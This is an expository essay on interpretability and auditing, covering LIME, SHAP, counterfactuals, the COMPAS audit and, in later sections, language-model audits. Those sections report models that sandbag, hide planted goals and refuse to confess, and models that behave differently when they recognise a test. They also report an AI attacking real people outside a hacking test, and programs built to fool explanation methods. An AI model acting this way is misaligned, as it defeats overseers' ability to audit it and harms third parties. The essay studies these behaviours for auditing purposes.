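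LIME's best-known example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The researchers deliberately trained a bad program to show to people, choosing 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. Still, the explanations probably helped, because they made the snow hard to miss.

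LIME can describe a program only in terms of the features that LIME switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that labels photographs "retro" if they have a sepia tint. Removing one patch at a time would not reveal the tint's role, because the tint is in every patch.

### Sharing out the difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. The members join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever the team gains when he joins. Because this depends on who joins first, the rule averages over every possible order. In Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, the features are the members and the winnings are the difference between the program's score for this case and its score for the reference. The share of feature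 *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

In the loan example, income and debt can change in only two orders. The reference case has a score of 1, for approval, and changing either input lowers it to 0, for refusal. Whichever input changes first accounts for the whole drop, and changing the other adds nothing. Each input's average share over the two orders is minus one half, and the two shares add up to minus one, the difference between refusal and approval.

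Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these desirable properties. The contributions add up to the score. A missing feature has a contribution of zero. If the program changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution does not fall. With its usual weights, LIME can violate the first and third properties, so Lundberg and Lee show how to choose weights that make it produce Shapley values.

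The proof applies only after somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be missing. SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results. If the bank compares the applicant with all its past customers, and the program approves 60% of them, her income and debt each get minus 0.3 instead of minus 0.5. The exact calculation requires four runs of the program for two features but more than a million for twenty, so in practice SHAP works with a sample.

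Shapley values are also little help in deciding what to do next. Someone with an income of 39.9 and debts of 500 is £100 short on income and £490,000 over the limit on debt, but would get minus one half for each, just like the applicant with 35 and 12.

### Finding the smallest change that would have helped

Counterfactual explanations are better suited to this, because they name a change that would have helped. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. To find one, they search for an altered case *x′* that gets the desired result *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real case *x*:

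$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

As λ rises, the search gives more weight to reaching the desired result. The distance *d* adds up the changes to all the features, dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing all of them a little, which makes the explanation easier to read.

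For the refused applicant, the nearest approved case has an income of 40 and debts of 10. Both features have to change, whatever the scale. But suppose the bank also lends to anyone with debts of at most 2, whatever they earn. The applicant could then get the loan in two ways, and the scale determines which counts as nearer. She might well disagree with the scale, since she knows whether she can expect a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

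The researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The network had 941 weights, which would not mean much to a student. The search looked for changes to each student's inputs that would have led to an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, it returned earlier grade averages of 8.4 and minus 1.6, and values for race that did not appear in the data. The results made more sense after the researchers rescaled the features and restricted race to the two values in the data. For example, a Black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if he had scored 33.5 and been white.

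That shows that the network's prediction for him depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result. Counterfactuals also do not show that the rule is good, as Loi and colleagues object.

A counterfactual describes only how the program's output depends on its inputs. Another of the networks estimated women's risk of diabetes, and one woman's counterfactual was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This does not mean that changing her insulin level would change her risk of diabetes, or that she could change it without affecting anything else. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that independence is a sensible assumption for people checking their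 records for mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez could have used a counterfactual for this purpose.

Anyone who can run the program can also check a counterfactual. They can enter an income of 40 and debts of 10 and see whether the program approves the loan, whereas no single run can confirm a weight of minus one third. Finding a counterfactual may be harder than checking it. Wachter and colleagues used a search algorithm that follows the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. The bank can calculate the gradients directly, but an outsider would have to search by trial and error.

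### Hiding a biased rule from the explanation

LIME and SHAP both run the program on altered cases, which are often unrealistic. Random changes to a criminal record might produce a 19-year-old who has spent 25 years in prison. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to build programs that hide their bias from both methods. Each program contains a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. It applies the biased rule to records that look real and the harmless rule to the rest, so LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule.

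They tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the defendants, the biased rule predicted high risk for every African American and no one else. The researchers invented this rule. It is not the COMPAS formula, although the defendant data came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME then ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test, and in one example the weight it gave to race changed from -0.42 to 0. The same trick worked on LIME for all the communities, and a similar one that hid the use of gender worked for 91% of the loan applicants.

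SHAP was harder to fool. Programs built to fool LIME did not fool it at all. Programs built to fool SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of the defendants, but for only 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up features. Shapley values have to add up to the whole difference in score, so when no single feature stands out, they divide the difference among several features, and race may get a share. The programs built to fool SHAP also agreed with the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of the real test records, depending on the dataset, because the detector sometimes mistook a real record for an altered one.

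The trick requires a dishonest company, so it does not show that explanations of ordinary programs are wrong. But auditors have to allow for dishonest companies, and researchers were still working on defences years later, as *SHLIME* (2025) shows. An auditor can also avoid strange cases by changing only the race in a real defendant's record. The result usually looks like another real defendant's record, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.

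### The bouncer's excuse

Slack and colleagues assume that the auditor chooses and runs the explanation method, but a customer usually gets her explanation from the bank. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the bank to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes.

A bank might secretly refuse everyone over 60. If a 62-year-old applies with an income of 50 and debts of 8, its program refuses her. The bank then makes up a rule that does not mention age but would also refuse her, such as a requirement that debts be below 7, and gives her that rule as the explanation. She can check that her debts are 8 and that the rule fits the refusal, but not whether the bank applies the rule to anyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation can expose this kind of lie. The bank also has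 many such rules to choose from, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore age would refuse her.

Comparing two applications can expose the lie. If a 40-year-old with the same income and debts gets a loan, the reason the bank gave cannot be the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that a program which uses a forbidden feature always has at least one. To see how easily a customer could find one, they trained 30 neural networks on the German loan data and swapped personal details between applicants. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status (which the data record as one feature) together changed 4.25% of the decisions. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that a customer would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% sure of catching the bank.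 Those numbers correspond to 99.9%; for 99%, about 107 and 1,704 pairs would be enough. A bank might well block a customer who sent in that many applications.

But these were ordinary networks that happened to make little use of the four features, so the experiment shows how hard it is to detect slight discrimination. Blatant discrimination is much easier to find. If a bank refused everybody over 60, one test that changed the age on an otherwise good application would reveal it. The result should worry a customer with one letter from the bank more than it worries a regulator who can submit unlimited applications.

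### When an honest explanation answers the wrong question

Even an honest bank can give an explanation that does not tell the applicant what she wants to know. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. It is linear if each feature's share depends only on that feature when the features do not interact. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature on the way from the reference case to the real one. The researchers ask whether someone who sees only the shares can tell if raising a feature would raise the score, or if the feature matters at all near this case.

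If a credit score depends only on income, completeness forces income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference score. The attribution is the same whether the score is rising, falling or flat at her level of income, so it doesn't show which. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some program has both, provided that programs can change slope between her case and the reference. Moderately large neural networks can do this. So no test of a program's behaviour near her that uses only such an attribution can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

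This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the input's immediate neighbourhood, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

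The loan example has a mild version of the same problem. No increase in income alone will get the applicant the loan, but if she hears that her income counted for minus one half, she may reasonably conclude that she should earn more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead. The bank could assign the whole minus one to income and debt together, so that she would at least know the two are connected.

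Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the blunter solution of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the program many times to find out. Their example is ten pixels of an X-ray where a watermark might appear. If the program's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect a noticeable effect of the watermark more than 90% of the time, without any false alarms. A computer can manage that many runs, though it would be a lot for a customer.

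Different methods also give different results, as does the same method under different settings. In the loan example, LIME gave three different answers depending on its weights. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the results of Integrated Gradients depended on whether the reference case had average or minimum values, and that nobody can tell in advance which to use without detailed knowledge of the program. A bank could try several methods and send its customers the result that makes the bank look best.

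### Do explanations have to be faithful?

A more basic complaint from critics of post-hoc explanations in medicine is that they only approximate the program's reasoning. Cynthia Rudin, who wants simple models for important decisions, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that human experts' explanations often do not match the process that led to their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. The paper adds that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are literally false.

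They also cite evidence that explanations help. In one experiment, radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the program highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The radiologists became more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations made people better at predicting how changing a program's input would change its output.

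The X-ray result is encouraging, but it does not support explanation from outside. The highlighting came from saliency maps, which use a model's gradients and so work only for neural networks and similar models. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge less encouraging results. Some teams of people and programs did worse with explanations than without them, people sometimes trusted a program as much after an empty explanation as after a real one, and some methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that post-hoc explanations are enough by themselves, and they recommend combining them with information about how a system was designed and tested.

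Both sides could say more clearly what an explanation should be faithful to. A counterfactual can be exactly true of what the program does, even though it doesn't describe how the program computes. It leaves out almost everything else about the program, which makes it incomplete but not false. This seems a good answer to Rudin. It is a weaker defence of LIME and SHAP, because the results of Slack and Bilodeau show that these methods can also mislead people about what the program does.

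### Language models

Methods like LIME and SHAP can still work on a language model, although its input is a long text instead of a form with two boxes and its output is usually another text. Researchers can delete words or passages from a prompt and measure how much less likely a particular answer becomes, for example to find which of several documents the model relied on. But as with the loan, if two documents contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing. A prompt with random words missing is also unlike most of what users write, so the model's reaction to it may not reveal much about its normal behaviour.

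Counterfactual tests carry over more easily, because a researcher can change one meaningful detail and still have a natural prompt, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they changed the AI's name in a fictional dilemma. Since language models usually choose their words partly at random, one changed answer proves little. Researchers have to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears, as Ashby advised for boxes that do not always react in the same way. They can start a new conversation each time so that earlier attempts do not affect the answer.

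These tests explain a tendency better than one particular answer. Developers with inside access can examine a model's internal states to find out how it arrived at an answer. People without that access often read the reasoning that many models now write out before answering. But that reasoning is also an output, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer. Adding a hint to the prompt is one way to check. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete.

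## Auditing a whole system, with and without access to its internals

An auditor collects many decisions and looks for patterns in them. This is necessary to find out whether a bank refuses women more often than men, or how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, because an explanation of one refused loan shows neither. The auditor can also use what happened after each decision, so auditing is the main way to gain what Kroll calls extensional understanding.

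### Records and paired tests

An observational audit uses decisions the system has already made. The auditor gathers the records, finds out what happened to the people in them, and compares groups. Using real cases is a great advantage, but the groups usually differ in many ways at once. Some outcomes are also missing. For example, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

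In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in only one attribute, and repeats this with many pairs. Investigators of housing discrimination have long used this method, sending a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes to ask about the same flat. Programs are easier to test than landlords, because the auditor can give both applications to identical copies of the program, while a landlord's mood may change between visits.

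A paired test shows the effect of an attribute the program receives. Changing an applicant's race would not reveal that a lending program used postcodes instead. The auditor could also change the postcode, but would then need another way to decide whether the bank had a good reason to use it. The test has the same limitation with COMPAS. Because the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, the program would pass a test that changed only the defendant's race, whatever an observational audit found.

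### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Northpointe calculates COMPAS scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Shortly before ProPublica published its investigation in 2016, the company told its reporters that the formula included education and employment, but did not share the calculations. The reporters therefore studied the scores, using methods described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

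The reporters chose Broward County in Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial, partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. They used 7,214 defendants to compare COMPAS's mistakes between groups.

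The reporters had to make two choices that later became important. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor municipal offences. The percentages below come from their counts.

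| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica also reported an overall success rate of 61%, but this is only the share of higher-risk ratings that proved right. Counting low ratings too, COMPAS rated 65% of defendants correctly. Its predictions of violent crime were right only 20% of the time.

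Northpointe defended the tool with the figures in the last row. About six in ten people with a higher-risk rating are arrested again, whatever their race, so a judge can draw much the same conclusion from that rating for any defendant. This is close to what statisticians call calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend equally often in every group.

The company also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk increases the number of people wrongly rated. It does, but ProPublica found a wider gap when it repeated the comparison with high scores alone. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

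ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also wrongly concludes that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It bases this on likelihood ratios, which compare how common a higher score is among people who reoffend and among people who do not. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But by the reporters' own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how far a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest, and the odds for white defendants were lower to begin with.

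COMPAS did not always meet Northpointe's standard either. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of the men but only 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who treated a high-risk rating as equivalent for men and women would therefore be too hard on women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two standards conflict

It may seem that a better tool could satisfy both sides. In general it cannot, as long as the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that a tool rates 100 people from each of two groups:

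| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 30 | 12 |
| Others rated higher risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In each group, the tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders and its higher-risk ratings are right 60% of the time, so it fully meets Northpointe's standard. But a member of group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get a higher-risk rating as a member of group B who does not reoffend. Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same reliability it also has more false alarms, and these fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

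The tool's owner could equalise the false alarms by wrongly rating 32 people in group B as higher-risk, instead of 8. Then only 12 of the 44 higher-risk ratings in group B (27%) would be right, and a judge would have to interpret the same rating differently for each group.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this follows from a simple identity:

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}\times c$$

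Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *r* is the share of higher-risk ratings that are right, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk. If two groups have the same *r* and *c* but a different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool's higher-risk ratings are never wrong or it identifies no reoffenders.

The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in Broward County could come from this alone. If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both races and equally good at identifying reoffenders, with *r* and *c* at their values for all defendants, the false alarm rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would have remained.

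The gap is not acceptable just because it follows from algebra. A defendant who would not have reoffended still has good reason to care about his chance of being wrongly rated. The reoffending rates are also open to question because they are based on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. Neither standard would reveal this, since both use new arrests to determine who reoffended.

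The reporters also made a mistake in the data. They required two years of follow-up for people who were not arrested again but did not apply the same cutoff to people who were, so they included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and finds that 36.2% of the defendants reoffended within two years, not 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the widely reported error rates, because each is calculated separately for people who reoffended or people who did not. But the mistake made COMPAS's higher-risk ratings look more reliable than they were. With the lower rate of reoffending and the same error rates, only about 52% of those ratings would be right, instead of 61%.

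### What the records could not show about the formula

The reporters also tested whether race affected the scores themselves. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It included each defendant's age group, sex, number of earlier offences, type of charge and later arrests. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were alike in these respects. Age had a larger effect, as defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged ones.

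It is still disputed whether this is a discovery about Northpointe's formula. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", and cites several critiques, including one by Cynthia Rudin and others. These critics think that the hidden formula may depend on race only through factors such as age and criminal history.

The regression sorted defendants into just three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose COMPAS gives a 26-year-old a higher score than a 44-year-old with the same record. If the Black defendants in the middle group were younger on average than the white ones, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race. The same could happen with anything on the COMPAS questionnaire that the reporters had no data on, such as education. The 45% is therefore good evidence of a disparity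 that the recorded factors did not account for, but weak evidence about what the formula contains.

The critics face a similar difficulty. They can show that a formula without race would fit the scores reasonably well, but many formulas fit the same records, and outsiders had only a few of the inputs. Northpointe could quickly settle much of the argument by publishing the calculation.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A county could reasonably ask why it should pay for a tool with 137 questions, but the result does not mean that COMPAS works like the simple formula. Two tools that are each right about 65% of people could in principle disagree about as many as 70% of them, because they could be wrong about different people.

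The audit revealed several reasons for Broward County to reconsider how it used COMPAS, even though the auditors had no access to Northpointe's secrets. It could not explain why a particular defendant scored 7 instead of 4. It was also badly suited to finding mistakes like the one in Glenn Rodríguez's assessment, because one wrong answer hardly changes an average over thousands of people. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* lists the difficulty of checking that scores come from correct inputs among the main problems with secret tools.

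### Looking for planted behaviour in language models

Nobody outside Northpointe can check which theory about COMPAS is right. Researchers who study language models avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden property, then asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can use these auditing games to compare methods, including those that require access to the model's internals.

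In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than access to a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor limited to these can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss the ones that matter. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can use its gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, look for signs of what it represents, or train it further to see whether an apparently missing ability returns. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation and information about training. They thought companies could allow all this under secure conditions without handing over the model.

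A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse than it can on a test of its abilities. From outside, a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. It also mentions an earlier game, run by Samuel Marks and others in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was graded.

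Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it examine 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

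The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most useful additional tools did not need access to the model's internals. One made the model continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a question, another made it write what a user might say next, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. By themselves these tools added nothing, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. When a second AI system wrote many varied prompts for them, the success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. For the model that was kind to Anthropic's staff, the tool that wrote users' messages repeatedly produced messages from users who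 said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas none of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find it.

Those inside tools examined or altered the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its units as it processes text. How much they helped depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the secret. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then undergone the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. After the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average.

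Extra information could do harm because the investigator, though free to ignore it, often didn't. One tool altered the activations in a way meant to make the model more honest, and the model then reported faults it did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads and succeeded only 22.3% of the time. In another case, an inside tool picked up activity related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests. This was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The investigator also misread results from outside tools. Summaries of test conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

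Inside tools did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 after a tool showed it that the model's activations related to AI regulation. It succeeded in 14 attempts with another inside tool and in 15 with the best outside tools.

This is strong evidence against assuming that inside access always produces a better audit, but weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues' argument. *AuditBench* tested one small investigator with a particular set of tools, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. All the main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours planted by narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their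 own. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Outside access also varies widely. Someone with only a public chat window usually cannot make a model continue raw text or choose the opening words of its answer. Their access is closest to what the investigator had when it succeeded 35.5% of the time. A company could give auditors these two abilities without revealing any of the model's parameters, and these results suggest that doing so would be an easy way to improve an audit.

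### When the system recognises a test

Auditors who submit their own inputs assume that the system will treat real inputs the same way. To fool LIME and SHAP, Slack and colleagues built programs that detected artificial records and treated them differently. Language models can do this without anyone intending it, because their training data includes a great deal about AI tests and made-up scenarios often look made up.

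UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

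A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested. Even a model that believes it is in a test might behave as it would anywhere else. But if a model raises the possibility in almost every run, its good behaviour may reflect a disposition to behave well in general or only in tests. Repeating the test does not help to decide between these explanations, because every repetition is also a test.

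XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the newer models recognising the tests.

An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested by running the same task with and without that information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very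 tentative. It also measures only the effect of the added line, since the model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without it.

Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. The right purpose and a wrong purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

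This seems to contradict peralice's result, but both make sense if what matters is the purpose that a model attributes to a test. The line that peralice added revealed not only that there was a test but also that it was about behaviour. If purpose is what matters, auditors could not correct for the problem by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

Access to a model's internals can help show how often recognising a test affects its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure isn't comparable with UK AISI's 96%, which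 comes from a different test and counts any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The internal evidence shows how often recognition affected a choice, but finding out how it changed the choice still requires comparing the choices themselves.

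In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied an incident from July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the UK AISI hacking test it was taking. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Their advice seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks its targets are simulated is dangerous if it is bad at telling whether they are.

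Observational audits largely avoid the problem because they use records of ordinary use rather than tests. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison because OpenAI has such records, which outsiders usually lack. ProPublica got its scores from a sheriff's office under a law that applies to public bodies. A private company has no similar duty to hand over its users' conversations, and users would not want an auditor to read many of them.

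## Philosophical accounts of explanation by beliefs and goals

An auditor gives an intentional explanation when she says that a model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. So does a chess player who says that the computer is protecting its queen. People constantly explain each other's behavior this way, usually without effort. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an explanation true, and in particular about whether examining the system's internal workings could refute it.

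### From beliefs and goals to an action

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how an observer who takes the intentional stance, or intentional strategy, should choose which beliefs and goals to attribute to a system. She works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. In 1971 Dennett gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. The mouse ought to know where both of them are, and it ought to want food and safety, so an observer who knows nothing about mouse brains can predict that it will go for the cheese. To explain what the mouse has already done, she looks for beliefs and wants that would make its choice sensible.

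Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, people in a room generally know who else is there, but not the ratio of spectacles to trousers, which is irrelevant to their interests. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett's rule for desires is to attribute basic ones first, such as desires for food, comfort and survival, and then desires for whatever the system believes will help to satisfy them.

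The observer also assumes that the system draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, at least those relevant to what it is doing. She has to start with a high estimate of its rationality, which she can lower later. If a mouse that knew about the cat might do something stupid anyway, knowing its beliefs would not help her predict its behavior.

One difficulty is that an observer can only attribute beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree may believe that it is raining if he wants to stay dry, or that the tree is about to drip if he wants to get wet. For animals, Dennett gets some independent evidence from their needs and from the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. Machines did not evolve, so an observer usually has to infer their goals from what people built or trained them to do. An intentional explanation of a machine therefore often relies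 on a design explanation, and both can be wrong if training produced something the designers did not intend.

### What makes an attribution true?

Dennett describes two common views of belief. On the first, whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is an internal fact about him, like whether he has a virus, and other people can only make educated guesses about it. On the second, it is more like whether he has style, and the answer depends partly on who is asking.

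Dennett takes something from each view. He holds that a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and that its beliefs are those that occur in the most predictive interpretation of it. People can choose whether to try the strategy, but whether it works is an objective matter. Dennett was still defending this approach a quarter of a century later in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

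The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians might be clever enough to predict every human movement from physics alone. To them, people would be like thermostats, so belief would seem to exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

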